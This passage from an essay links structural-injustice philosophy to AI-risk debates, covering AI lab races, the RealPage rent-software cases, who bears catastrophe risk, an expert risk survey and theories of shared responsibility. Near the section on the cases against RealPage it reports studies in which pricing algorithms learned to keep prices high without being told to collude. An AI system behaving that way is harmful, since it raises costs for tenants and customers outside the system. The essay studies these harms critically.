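In his chapter of Browne and McKeown's collection, Jonathan Wolff suggests why this kind of inequality lasts. The unintended effects of a practice can be good for some people and bad for others. If they are bad for people with the power to change the practice, those people will probably change it. If they are bad only for others, the powerful may not notice, or may dismiss them as the way the world is. Over time, the practices that survive tend to be those that suit the powerful. Wolff compares this to evolution because it can happen without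 anyone planning it.

For example, suppose a city adopts two parking rules for sensible reasons. One makes it hard for company directors to park near their offices, and the other makes it hard for cleaners to reach the same offices before dawn. The directors complain and the council soon drops the first rule, but the second may last for decades.

Wolff adds that people may lack the words to protest. He quotes the philosopher Alison Jaggar, who recalled that when she was young, terms such as "sexism", "sexual harassment" and "date rape" did not yet exist, and she had only vague feelings that something was wrong. The leaders of AI companies, by contrast, have the words to describe the race and often talk about it.

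If Wolff's account applied to the race between AI labs, we would expect the race to end quickly, because a disaster could ruin the labs' owners and kill their managers along with everyone else, and these are some of the most powerful people in the world. But the race can continue because none of them can end it alone. Wolff says that powerful people can often make changes "at least if they coordinate their actions with others", but competitors find coordination difficult. Coordination between countries is harder still because, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe note, no higher authority can make governments keep their promises.

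The most important difference between the two mechanisms is that structural injustice can last because people who could end it benefit from it or don't notice it, whereas a race can last even though everyone in it would be better off if it stopped. Wolff provides an exception, though. He reads Karl Marx as saying that capitalists are trapped too, since an employer who pays more than the market rate will probably go out of business. Some employers may want to pay more but be unable to afford it unless their competitors do the same. Their workers' poverty could then be an injustice that persists for the same reason as an AI race.

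### Would everyone sign an agreement to end it?

One way to tell the two mechanisms apart is to ask whether everyone involved would sign a binding agreement to end the harmful practice. Somebody would enforce the agreement, so nobody would have to worry about cheating. The two equally matched labs described earlier would sign, because each can expect 3 if they race and 5 if both are careful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe are describing such cases when they write of "mutual gains" from cooperation. Their example of what cooperation can achieve is the Montreal Protocol, in which countries agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

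Landlords who ask for large deposits are in a different position. Suppose every landlord in a city asks for three months' rent in advance. The rule benefits each landlord by 1, because it covers damage and unpaid rent, and harms each tenant without savings by 4, because she may lose the flat. Ending the rule would help her far more than it would hurt her landlord, but he would not sign an agreement to end it, since he would lose 1. No rival is forcing him to ask for a deposit, and he would not be better off if all landlords gave up the rule together. As Wolff says, an injustice can bring a small gain to some people and disaster to others.

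If the tenant paid the landlord 2 to sign, he would be better off by 1 and she by 2. But she has no savings, which is why the deposit hurt her. She could offer to pay in instalments, but the landlord wants a deposit because tenants sometimes fail to pay. So the result of the test can depend on whether the agreement may include compensation and whether the people harmed could afford to pay it.

The test also gives an unclear answer when one lab is far ahead. Suppose the leading lab would win a race nine times out of ten. If both labs go fast, there is a 40% chance of disaster, so the leader can expect 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 = 5.4 and its rival 0.6. Now suppose somebody proposes a pause that would let the rival catch up. Both labs would then be careful and have equal chances, so each could expect 5. The rival would sign, but the leader would refuse because 5.4 is more than 5.

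Small changes could persuade the leading lab to sign. If a disaster would also make it lose 2 that it already has, its expected payoff from racing would fall to 4.6 and it would sign. It would also sign an agreement that made both labs careful but preserved its lead, because its expected payoff would then be 9. Its rival's would be 1, which is still better than 0.6. The leader may therefore be refusing only because the terms are wrong, whereas no agreement that simply ended the deposit rule would suit the landlord.

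Wolff's examples show that the test does not tell us whether a harm is unjust. He imagines people who heat their homes with fallen wood because it suits them, and who together pollute the air they all breathe. They gather the wood themselves, so nobody profits from anyone else's harm. Wolff thinks they have a strong reason to act together, but that the smoke need not be an injustice. He also considers shoppers who leave a mall to buy online. Some of the shops may close, and others may make a smaller but still decent profit. The shoppers would not agree to go back, yet it is debatable whether they have treated the shopkeepers unjustly.

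| Practice | Would everyone involved sign an agreement to end it? | Is it unjust? |
|---|---|---|
| **Two equal labs race** | Yes | Not to the labs, though it may be to people who share the danger |
| **Households burn gathered wood** | Yes, if each values clean air more than the fire | Wolff thinks it need not be |
| **Employers pay little because their rivals do** | Perhaps, if the employers would prefer to pay more | Plausibly, if it leaves workers deprived |
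| **Landlords ask for large deposits** | No | Plausibly, if it leaves tenants at risk of homelessness |
| **Shoppers abandon a mall** | No | Debatable |

The test does show whether the people involved mainly need a way to trust each other or whether some of them would have to give something up. Most models of AI races concern the need for trust, and Young's housing example mainly concerns a conflict of interest. But low wages can also involve a need for trust, and a race with a clear leader can involve a conflict of interest.

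### Rent-setting software

Both groups have a real case to examine in the American rental market. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends a rent for each flat. Nguyen (2026), in *Court Sides with Attorney General Rayfield*, a press release from Oregon's Department of Justice, summarises the allegations against the company. Its accusers say that landlords who used the software had to share information that competitors normally keep secret, such as the rents tenants actually paid, the discounts they received and the flats about to become vacant. RealPage allegedly pooled this information, used it to recommend rents to competing landlords, and pushed property managers to accept the recommendations automatically.

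*Algorithmic Price Fixing and Housing Justice*, from the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, describes the critics' main worry. Hundreds of landlords in a city could receive similar advice drawn from the same data, and so behave like a cartel without speaking to one another. *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (2025) explains that lawyers and economists call this "hub-and-spoke" collusion. In this case, RealPage would be the hub and the landlords would be the spokes.

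Landlords who compete for tenants face much the same problem as AI companies that compete for customers. They would all earn more if they all kept rents high, but each can fill empty flats by charging a little less than the others. Tenants benefit from this undercutting, so software that helps landlords stop it solves the landlords' collective-action problem at the tenants' expense. Competition protects the tenants in this market, whereas safety researchers usually regard competition as the danger and cooperation as the remedy. Whether a collective-action problem is bad for society depends on how it affects people outside the group that has it.

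If the software raised the landlords' profits, they would not agree to give it up and might well agree to keep using it, which is roughly what the government accuses them of doing.

### Did the software raise rents?

Landlords who use the software could charge higher rents for two reasons. It may help each of them react faster to changes in demand, or it may recommend rents that maximise their combined profits, as though they were one company. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, tried to separate these effects using data on apartment buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019.

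In a boom, faster reactions and coordination should both lead to higher rents and more empty flats than in buildings without the software, so data from a boom cannot distinguish them. In a recession, landlords who react quickly should cut rents and fill more flats, whereas landlords who coordinate should keep rents up and accept more vacancies. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings with the software had lower rents and fewer empty flats than similar buildings without it. During the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they had higher rents and more empty flats. This is strong evidence that the software helped landlords react faster, which sometimes benefited tenants.

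Calder-Wang and Kim then looked at neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same program. If the software only made landlords quicker to react, rents and occupancy in those buildings should rise or fall together as the program spread. Instead, rents were higher and occupancy was lower, which suggests coordination. They found no significant effect between users of different programs, which is consistent with coordination through shared software. But differences in landlords' costs could produce a similar pattern, so Calder-Wang and Kim also estimated how renters in ten cities respond to prices. They then compared the rents landlords would charge if each maximised its own profits with the rents they would charge if they maximised joint profits. For users of the same program, the assumption of joint profit maximisation fitted the data better.

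Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added an average of $25 a month to the rent of each of about 4.2 million flats in 2019, which would come to more than $1.2 billion a year. The evidence is weaker for the period after RealPage bought its main competitor at the end of 2017, because the test no longer gave a clear answer for the two programs' users as a single group. Calder-Wang and Kim use "coordination" to mean only that rents look as though landlords were maximising joint profits. They did not observe anybody coordinating, and they do not judge whether anyone broke the law.

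In *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), the White House Council of Economic Advisers also tried to isolate the effect of coordination, and its estimate was much higher. It put the effect at an average of $70 a month in buildings that used such software, or more than $3.8 billion in 2023, according to *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*, a summary by the housing campaign group NLIHC. Neither estimate measures the software's total effect on rents, which would also include the times when it made landlords cut them.

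In an article on the PYMNTS website, the economist Luke Froeb, the mathematician Steven Tschantz and the law professor Daniel Sokol give a reason to expect a small effect. A landlord who raises the rent normally risks losing tenants to a competitor. If the competitor's building is almost full, few tenants can move there, so the landlord gains little from an arrangement that stops the competitor undercutting him. On this view, a shortage of flats already gives landlords much of the power that a cartel would give them.

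Landlords who share information can also raise rents without colluding. A landlord who learns that nearby buildings are nearly full may independently decide to charge more. The preliminary paper *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to distinguish rents that better information could explain from rents that would require landlords to punish anyone who undercut the rest.

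### The cases against RealPage

Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators in late 2022. A federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements of their combined case, according to a filing of 15 October 2026 reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). According to the official settlement website, run by Angeion Group, the defendants who settled deny wrongdoing and the court has not decided who was right.

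The US Justice Department and several states brought a separate case against RealPage in August 2024, and later added several large landlords. The department settled with RealPage in November 2025. ProPublica reported that, under the agreement, the company will stop surveying landlords for confidential data and stop offering software that uses such data to recommend rents to their competitors. RealPage did not have to pay damages or admit wrongdoing, according to Rico (2025), and its lawyer said in National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* that the company denied any wrongdoing. Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* that a federal judge approved the deal in May 2026.

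Nine states are still pursuing their case against RealPage. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026) says that a judge refused to dismiss it around the beginning of October 2026. The District of Columbia has its own case against RealPage and several landlords, but a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

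The landlords' settlements suggest which software features worried the government. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge, a large property manager, would bar the company from using outside software that pools confidential data from different owners. It would also bar software with a built-in minimum rent or limit on rent cuts, unless Willow Bridge or the building's owner had chosen the limit without using competitors' confidential data. The software's supplier could not reward Willow Bridge for accepting recommended rents. Any of these features could discourage a landlord from undercutting the others.

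### Can a structural harm have a defendant?

If RealPage and its customers conspired to raise rents, the harm may not seem structural. Browne would probably classify it as ordinary wrongdoing, because investigators can trace it to particular companies. But according to the introduction to Browne and McKeown's collection, she also thinks a harm can move from one category to the other. Before anyone investigated the software, a tenant whose rent went up could see only a tight housing market. Lawyers and economists have since identified companies she can accuse. If "traceable" means traceable with the evidence people have now, then the injustice she suffers would, oddly, stop being structural when a lawyer found the right document, even though nothing else about her situation had changed.

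Young leaves room for both descriptions, because she thinks finding some people guilty of specific wrongs does not absolve everyone else who contributes to the outcome. The estimates of the software's effect support her view. If it raised rent by $25 a month, it would have added $75 to a deposit of three months' rent, and at $70 a month it would have added $210. Either sum would matter to someone in Sandy's position, but even without it she would have been unable to pay the rest of the deposit.

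Under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, the answer depends on whose behaviour we imagine changing. If one landlord had stopped using the software, rents across the city would have stayed about the same. Much more would have changed if RealPage had stopped pooling the data, because Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that after buying its main competitor it supplied more than 95% of the landlords who used such software. The harm therefore looks structural from a landlord's position but not from RealPage's. RealPage resembles the emperors of 1914 more than the railway planners, though another software company might have taken its place if the law allowed it.

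The law is uncertain. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade but not competitors independently charging similar prices. The Justice Department argues in its case against Willow Bridge that landlords agreed with RealPage to align their pricing, and that they understood the software would probably have this effect. McQuade (2025), writing in the *Iowa Law Review*, argues that current antitrust law does not deal adequately with the scheme and that legislators need to pass new laws. If McQuade is right, part of the problem is that the rules let landlords coordinate through software in ways they could not in person. Young's account fits this situation well because she was most concerned with harms that people cause while following accepted rules.

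It would apply even better if the prosecutors were wrong about collusion. Suppose the software raised rents only because each landlord understood the market better and made his own decision. Tenants would still pay more because of many people's combined choices, but there would be no conspiracy to punish.

Future pricing software may make such cases more common. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues in 2020, pricing algorithms learned by trial and error to keep prices high, although nobody had instructed them to collude. A study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, cited by Calder-Wang and Kim, provides some evidence from real markets. It found that prices rose after stations adopted pricing algorithms in places with two competing stations, but not in places with only one. A station without a local competitor has nobody to coordinate with, so this pattern suggests that the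 algorithms weakened competition and did not merely help each station set a better price. If algorithms can weaken competition without sharing secret data or taking instructions from a common supplier, prosecutors may find it much harder to name a defendant.

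## Who is harmed?

In most examples of structural injustice, the victims are easy to find, even when it is hard to say who is responsible. When software pushes up rents, prosecutors may struggle to name a defendant, but the victims are the tenants who pay the higher rent every month. Researchers can count and interview the people who suffer. These people share a social position, such as low-paid tenant, agency worker or Black patient, and the position usually remains after a person leaves it. If Sandy found a better job and bought a house, another single mother would soon be looking for a flat near the mall.

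The harm also tends to recur. The hospital software relied on past claims, so a patient who had trouble getting treatment one year could score too low the next, miss the extra help and continue to have trouble.

AI safety researchers more often describe victims by their number. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population but people could eventually recover, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) counts smaller harms as catastrophic, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. These definitions don't depend on who the victims are. In some of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples, the potential victims are whole countries, such as one that loses its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

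The phrase "full potential" includes people who do not exist yet. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild, and their descendants might live on Earth for a billion years. He expected most readers to think the opposite.

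It is not always clear that future people can be victims, though. If gradual disempowerment leaves our great-grandchildren with no say in how they live, they will have grounds for complaint. But if a catastrophe kills everyone first, they will never exist, and it is hard to say that someone who never exists has lost anything. Parfit could call this outcome terrible without identifying a victim, but Young could not easily call it an injustice to people who never exist, because they never occupy a social position.

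### "Humanity" as a victim

One objection to safety researchers' talk of "humanity" is that it hides who would suffer first and who makes money in the meantime. Schiff's discussion of global warming in *Power and Responsibility* supports this objection. Warming affects everyone in principle, but rich countries can change how they produce and consume more easily than poor ones. A problem that everyone shares can therefore still fit Young's definition of structural injustice, since it threatens some groups with deprivation and leaves others with more opportunities. Some people even profit from a general disaster, as predatory lenders did from the 2008 financial crisis.

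Judging recovery for humanity as a whole can hide lasting harm to particular peoples. Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that disease, war and the collapse of societies killed about 56 million people in the Americas in the century or so after Columbus arrived. That was around 90% of the people living there and perhaps a tenth of the world's population. By Grey and Segerie's definition, it was a catastrophe from which humanity recovered, even though many of the peoples who suffered it did not and European settlers took their land.

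Averages can hide severe losses to a few people. Suppose 90 people gain 10 each from a policy and another 10 people lose 50 each. The average gain is 4, so the policy looks good, although it may have ruined the 10 people who lost. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) recommends that anyone judging a high-stakes use of AI report the expected benefit and the possible losses side by side, and check whether the losses are concentrated among vulnerable groups.

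Safety researchers can reply that the worst off are part of humanity too. An event that killed everyone would kill Sandy and her children. A smaller catastrophe would probably hurt them more than the owners of an AI lab, because Sandy's family has no savings to live on. Anyone who cares most about poor people therefore has a strong reason to prevent catastrophes.

This is a good answer to people who think that only the rich need to worry about catastrophic risk, but it does not address the complaint about profit. When two labs race, Sandy shares the danger without having any claim on the profits.

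### The financial crisis of 2008

The reply assumes that the losses from a global disaster would follow existing disadvantage. Financial crises are a useful precedent, because they also grow out of many people's ordinary decisions and can harm people who had no part in those decisions. *Economic contagion and a pro-poor social epidemiology* (Moellendorf, 2021) traces how trouble with American mortgages in 2007 made people poorer on other continents.

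Much of the damage came through falling investment, exports and remittances, the money that migrant workers send home. By 2009, net flows of private capital to developing countries had fallen nearly 70% from their 2007 peak. Remittances fell by only about 6%, but they were worth more than three times as much as official aid, so even a small drop mattered. Growth in emerging and developing countries fell from 8.3% in 2007 to 1.2% in 2009.

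In 2010 the World Bank expected that, by the end of that year, 64 million more people would be living on less than $1.25 a day than if the crisis had not happened. It also thought that 30,000 to 50,000 children in sub-Saharan Africa may have died of malnutrition in 2009 because of the crisis. Both figures are less certain than a count because they depend on an estimate of what would have happened without the crisis. The Bank's rule of thumb, that each lost percentage point of growth traps 20 million people in poverty, would have implied more than 140 million people in poverty because of the crisis, rather than 64 million.

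Rich people also lost money, and by the spring of 2009 several stock markets in Latin America and Asia had fallen by about half. But an investor who lost half the value of her shares still had the other half, while a family living on $1.30 a day would fall below the World Bank's poverty line if it lost just over five cents of that income.

Moellendorf explains the difference using the work of Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen, who argued that people starve in a famine when food becomes too expensive for them and they have no other legal claim to it. Similarly, someone whose whole income depends on exports or remittances is vulnerable to a distant crisis if nothing replaces that income when it stops. If two workers lose the same job in the same week, the one without unemployment insurance may go hungry while the other does not. Moellendorf thinks this kind of poverty is plausibly a structural injustice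 in Young's sense, because no particular borrower, mortgage broker or bank employee caused it.

Similarly, Covid-19 threatened everyone, but people in rich countries generally got vaccines sooner. In Browne and McKeown's collection, the philosopher Ryoa Chung recalls that in 2020 India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to waive patents on essential medicines, including Covid vaccines, and the richest countries refused.

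We can't tell from either precedent exactly what an AI disaster would do. If AI replaced lawyers and programmers before cleaners, some fairly well-off people would lose their incomes first. Human extinction would kill everyone. The pattern of 2008 is most likely to recur in slow or partial disasters, where savings, insurance and citizenship still protect the people who have them.

### What 272 experts expected

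Researchers rarely put discrimination and AI races on the same scale. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to do so. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. 214 experts completed all three rounds, which took place between September and November 2025.

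The experts considered 24 risks, but each rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the next five years. They did this twice, first assuming that nobody took new precautions, then assuming that governments and organisations took practical, cost-effective ones. A harm counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion.

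Assuming no new precautions, the experts rated the severity of competitive dynamics at 3.49 out of 5 on average, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. They put the chance that competition would lead to a catastrophe at 16.6%. For the concentration of power, which included the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, the figures were 3.47 and 18.0%. The margins of error overlap so much that the difference between 16.6% and 18.0% means little.

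The experts thought precautions would cut the chance of competition causing a catastrophe to 7%, but that inequality and unemployment would still have an 11% chance of causing one. One expert explained that inequality is "deeply entrenched in economic and social systems". Saeri and colleagues left the precautions vague, and different experts may have imagined different ones, so it would be rash to conclude that competition is easier to fix than inequality.

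Unfair discrimination did not rank in the top five. The experts put its chance of causing a catastrophe, even with precautions, between 5% and 10%. This partly reflects the severity scale, which MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap* sets out in full. The third level includes institutionalised discrimination and 1 to 99 deaths. The fourth includes apartheid-like conditions and up to a million deaths. Only oppression "at global scale" counts as catastrophic. Someone who thought institutionalised discrimination was much worse than 99 deaths would have drawn up a different scale and might have got a different ranking.

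The scale also doesn't measure how a loss is distributed. A loss of $100 billion could mean about $12 from every person on Earth, which most people would survive without difficulty, or $100,000 from each of a million families. Both would meet the threshold for a catastrophe.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, reports that the experts also rated how vulnerable different groups were, based on how much each depends on AI and how badly a failure would hurt it. For nearly every risk, the typical rating was 4 or 5 out of 5 for people who use AI and for people affected by other people's AI. Developers mostly got 3 or 4. Companies that supply computing power and data got 2 for most risks, which gives some support to the complaint that the word "humanity" hides who is safe.

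But these groups are defined by roles in the AI industry and its market, not by social position in Young's sense. A bank director and a cleaner can both be "affected stakeholders". One expert asked for a separate category for people such as loan applicants, who are harmed by a bank's biased software without using it themselves. We cannot tell from the study whether poor people or ethnic minorities are more exposed than others in the same group.

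There are other reasons to treat the ranking with caution. The experts specialized in AI risk, so they may worry about it more than most people do, and they had no proven record as forecasters. Different experts rated different risks, so the ranking partly reflects differences between the panels. Of the 211 experts whose region the study lists, only two came from Africa and three from Latin America and the Caribbean, so people from some of the places that suffered most in 2009 had little say.

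Ratings also depend on what people compare a harm with. One participant described a formula for estimating kidney function that works less well for some patients, who may then miss out on transplants and die. If the alternative were an expensive blood test that many of these patients could not get, it would be unclear how many of the deaths to blame on the formula, and asking more experts would not settle the question.

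### Can wealthy people suffer structural injustice?

Wealth protects people from many harms, but it is only one part of a person's social position. A rich Black woman may still see a doctor who takes her symptoms less seriously because of her race. By contrast, an investor who lost half her money in 2008 suffered because of many other people's choices, but she was not a victim of structural injustice by Young's definition if she was never at risk of poverty or domination.

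In a chapter of Browne and McKeown's collection, Schiff distinguishes two kinds of vulnerability. "Precarity" means having weak social, economic and political support, and "fragility" means struggling to adapt when conditions change. Privileged people are usually somewhat protected from both, until a crisis shows how much they depend on arrangements that can fail. Schiff warns that they may then try to recover their position at the expense of people below them.

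The milder form of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their influence but not their money, is a harder case. Someone can be dominated without being poor, like a rich merchant whose king is free to seize his ships at any time. If a few people controlled the AI systems that ran the economy, everyone else, including millionaires, could suffer structural injustice.

If nobody controlled those systems, the case would be less clear, because Young's definition requires that some people benefit, and there might be no one who does. Even Wolff, who doubts this requirement, accepts that domination may need a dominator, and it is debatable whether a network of automated companies could be one.

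### Is it unjust to put people at risk?

Young's and Wolff's accounts of structural injustice both cover threatened harm, so on either account people can suffer an injustice before the harm occurs. Young thought Sandy was already a victim while she still had a home.

Philosophers disagree about whether a risk that comes to nothing harms anyone. Suppose a man points a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at a sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger. The gun does not fire, and she never finds out. Stephen Perry has argued that a risk is not a harm in itself, and the neighbour's life seems to go on exactly as before. Claire Finkelstein thinks that being exposed to a risk makes a person worse off. John Oberdiek argues that such exposure takes away safe options, much as hidden traps make some paths across a field unsafe even for a walker who misses them. Even if Perry is right about harm,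 most of us would say the man wronged his neighbour.

If every imposed risk were a wrong, nobody could drive a car. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2003 that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Traffic can meet this condition, because a pedestrian faces some danger from other people's cars but also benefits from ambulances, buses and deliveries, and may drive herself.

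The race between two labs looks worse by this standard. Their managers choose to take the risk and hope to win, while a farmer on another continent has no say and isn't competing. She might still benefit if the winner's technology gave her cheap medicine. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) discusses an argument that, because global economic practices are unjust, there are duties to share the benefits of advanced technology with everyone. If the labs and their governments met such duties, the risk would be more like the risk from traffic.

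Even then, the farmer would have no control over how much danger she faced. Kritika Maheshwari and Sven Nyholm argued in 2022 that imposing a risk can be wrong because it involves domination. On this view, a lab that could endanger her whenever it liked might be treating her unjustly even if its technology never failed. The complaint would be weaker if elected governments limited the danger, at least for citizens who could vote those governments out. The farmer would also need a say, and voting in her own country would not give her any over a lab abroad.

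## Who is responsible when no single person is to blame?

A farmer endangered by a race between two labs can at least name the labs. Sandy has nobody comparable to accuse, since most of the people who contributed to the shortage of cheap flats do not know she exists. Young thought such cases call for a second idea of responsibility alongside blame. AI safety researchers have no equally developed theory and mostly ask which incentives to change, although some worry that this makes it too easy for AI companies to escape blame.

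### Two models of responsibility

Young called the familiar way of assigning responsibility the liability model. We trace a harm to a person or organisation that caused it, then ask whether they acted voluntarily and knew enough about what they were doing. If so, they deserve blame and may have to pay compensation or accept punishment. Young also included strict liability, under which people must answer for some harms even if they were not at fault.

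Young called the alternative "political responsibility" in her 2003 lecture and the "social connection model" in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005). It holds that everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust structure shares a responsibility to help change it, even if nobody can trace a particular part of the harm to them. The table gives the five differences she listed in 2003.

| | Liability model | Social connection model |
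|---|---|---|
| **Who is responsible** | Particular people or organisations, which usually clears the others | Everyone who contributes, even if some are also guilty of specific wrongs |
| **What has gone wrong** | Somebody departed from normal, acceptable behaviour | Normal behaviour may itself be part of the problem |
| **Main concern** | What happened in the past | What people can change in future |
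| **What people must do** | Something fairly definite, such as paying damages | Work towards a result, using their own judgment about how |
| **How they hold the responsibility** | Separately | Together with others |

Young's main example in 2005 was the clothing industry. The American department store J.C. Penney bought clothes through an importer, which passed its orders to a Filipino exporter. The exporter hired a contractor, who divided the work among small factories and people sewing at home. If a factory manager hires thugs to beat workers, he is guilty of a crime, and the liability model handles his case well. But convicting him would not change the low prices and tight deadlines that affect every factory in the chain. Young observed that campaigners rarely ask for a bad factory to close, because two more would probably open elsewhere.

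In Young's view, the store and its customers therefore share responsibility for working conditions, though they are not to blame for the beatings. A customer might join a campaign or persuade her university to change its supplier. Refusing to buy a shirt would achieve little by itself. In the 2005 version, Young replaced personal discretion in her list of differences with the claim that people can meet this kind of responsibility only by acting together.

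Young thought the workers share the responsibility too, because they have the most to gain from change and know the factories best, though she did not think they were to blame. Where employers crush unions, she added, workers need support from people who are safer and richer.

### How much should each person do?

An obvious objection is that the model makes nearly everyone responsible for nearly everything. Someone who rents a flat, buys clothes and drives to work contributes to many structures and cannot spend her life reforming them all. Young thought that severe and lasting violations of basic rights should come first. In 2003 she also proposed four considerations:

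- **Connection:** people have this responsibility because their own actions help to sustain the injustice, and not simply because somebody is suffering.
- **Power:** people with limited time should concentrate on the structures they can influence most. The head of a zoning board can do more about housing than a tenant can.
- **Privilege:** people who benefit from a structure can usually adapt to change without hardship. A well-paid flat buyer has little power over the market but could afford to pay more tax for public housing.
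- **Interest:** victims have the strongest reason to seek change and often understand the problem best, so their views should carry particular weight.

*Responsibility for Justice* gives a slightly different list: power, privilege, interest and collective ability. Collective ability is how easily people can act with others, as members of a tenants' association or a trade union can. The book presumably drops connection because connection explains why someone has a responsibility at all, while the list is meant to determine how much responsibility they have.

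These considerations often conflict. The people with the most power to change a structure frequently have the strongest interest in keeping it, so Young wanted the less powerful to put pressure on them. But she gave no way of weighing one consideration against another. A customer can use Young's list to help decide which campaign to join, but not to work out when they have done enough. This is a weakness, but perhaps not a fatal one, since parents and citizens live with similar vagueness about their responsibilities.

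### Letting people off

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum raised a different problem in her foreword to *Responsibility for Justice*. Suppose the residents of a city learn that they share responsibility for a housing shortage, then do nothing about it for twenty years. If responsibility for structural injustice is only forward-looking, they are still obliged to act but can't be blamed for having done nothing. Nussbaum thought that people who ignore such a responsibility become guilty of ignoring it.

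*Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (Barry and Ferracioli, 2013) raises the same objection, that people have less reason to act now if they know nobody will hold their inaction against them later. The model can also be unfair to those who behaved well. For example, one country might waste its money on its army and be unable to afford better working conditions, while another saves carefully and treats its workers generously. If only present ability matters, the second country may have to pay for both.

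Young could answer that she never meant to replace the liability model, so she can blame people for neglecting a shared responsibility. Barry and Ferracioli think this would bring her view much closer to the one she criticised. That shift seems worth accepting, since people can be blameless for contributing to a shortage and still be at fault for ignoring it once they understand it. But neglect is hard to prove. A resident who did nothing about housing may say that she was busy campaigning against sweatshops, and under Young's model that choice is largely hers.

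Barry and Ferracioli also argue that liability covers more than Young supposed. She thought a person was liable only if the harm would have been absent or smaller without that person's action. But suppose Alice and Helen each light a fire big enough to burn down Tony's house, and the two fires join and destroy it. Neither woman made a difference, since the other's fire would have destroyed the house anyway, yet the law would hold both liable.

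A million customers are less like Alice and Helen, because no single purchase could keep a sweatshop open. Some legal theorists use a broader test that might still apply. Under this test, an action contributes to a harm if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm. Suppose a factory needs 10,000 orders to survive and receives 15,000. No single order makes a difference, but each belongs to a group of 10,000 that would be just enough, so every customer contributed. Barry and Ferracioli would ask customers to bear some of the burden of reform if they could learn what would help and do it without great sacrifice.

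Young had a practical reason for avoiding the language of liability. She thought that people who feel accused look for excuses or somebody else to blame, and that executives become indignant when campaigners blame them for sweatshops. Barry and Ferracioli reply that the campaign against sweatshops succeeded partly because it blamed companies such as Nike. Each claim could be true of a different audience, and neither side offers much evidence.

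McKeown objects that Young is too gentle with governments and companies that could end an injustice but choose not to. Barry and Ferracioli agree, and suggest that political leaders' bad housing decisions largely explain Sandy's situation.

Young did blame some powerful people. She saw no excuse for American authorities that failed to enforce labour standards in the clothing industry. She was more forgiving of poor countries, which compete for investment and have often cut public spending under pressure from the International Monetary Fund, leaving them with too few inspectors. This distinction is sensible, but she did not apply it to the officials in Sandy's city, who had more money and more choices, so McKeown's complaint seems justified in their case.

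### Blame and the duty to repair

Some of this dispute comes from using "responsible" in two senses. Himmelreich and Lim distinguish attributive responsibility, which means deserving praise or blame, from substantive responsibility, which concerns what a person is required to do. For example, someone who accidentally spills water on your laptop may not be to blame, but she should still pay for the damage.

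Himmelreich and Lim recommend focusing on substantive responsibility for structural injustice. The maker of the hospital software, for example, could have a duty to correct it even if no one there was at fault for choosing to predict cost. They do not want to leave all such repairs to the state, because large technology companies also shape people's lives. They add in a note that some of those involved may still deserve blame.

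The laptop example shows that a person can owe a repair without being to blame, but it involves one person and one spill, so it is close to the strict liability that Young had already included in the liability model. It doesn't show how to divide a repair among a million people, which still requires Young's considerations of power and privilege.

The duty to repair also has a limit for AI safety researchers, who worry about harms that nobody could repair. After human extinction, there would be no one to compensate or punish. This is a good reason to concentrate on prevention, but not to ignore fault, because people may take more care if they expect others to blame them for taking risks.

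### When is a disaster an accident?

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the safety researcher David Krueger (2023) objects, like Zwetsloot and Dafoe, to dividing AI disasters into accidents and misuse. He thinks most of the risk of an AI catastrophe is structural, like climate change. He considers "misuse" the wrong word because almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He also objects to "accident" because it makes the result sound unforeseeable. As he wrote in reply to a comment, "A known side-effect is not an accident," and he thinks many people would accept some chance of catastrophe in return for a large personal benefit.

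Other researchers disagreed with Krueger about the word "accident". Steven Byrnes pointed out that people often get blamed for accidents. President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, for instance, assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah thought "structural" was more likely than "accident" to let companies off. He noted that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas a "structural" problem sounds like one in which no particular organisation did wrong. Krueger accepted that this was a good point, but he still worried that without the word "structural", people would tell developers to be more careful and overlook the incentives that push them to be careless.

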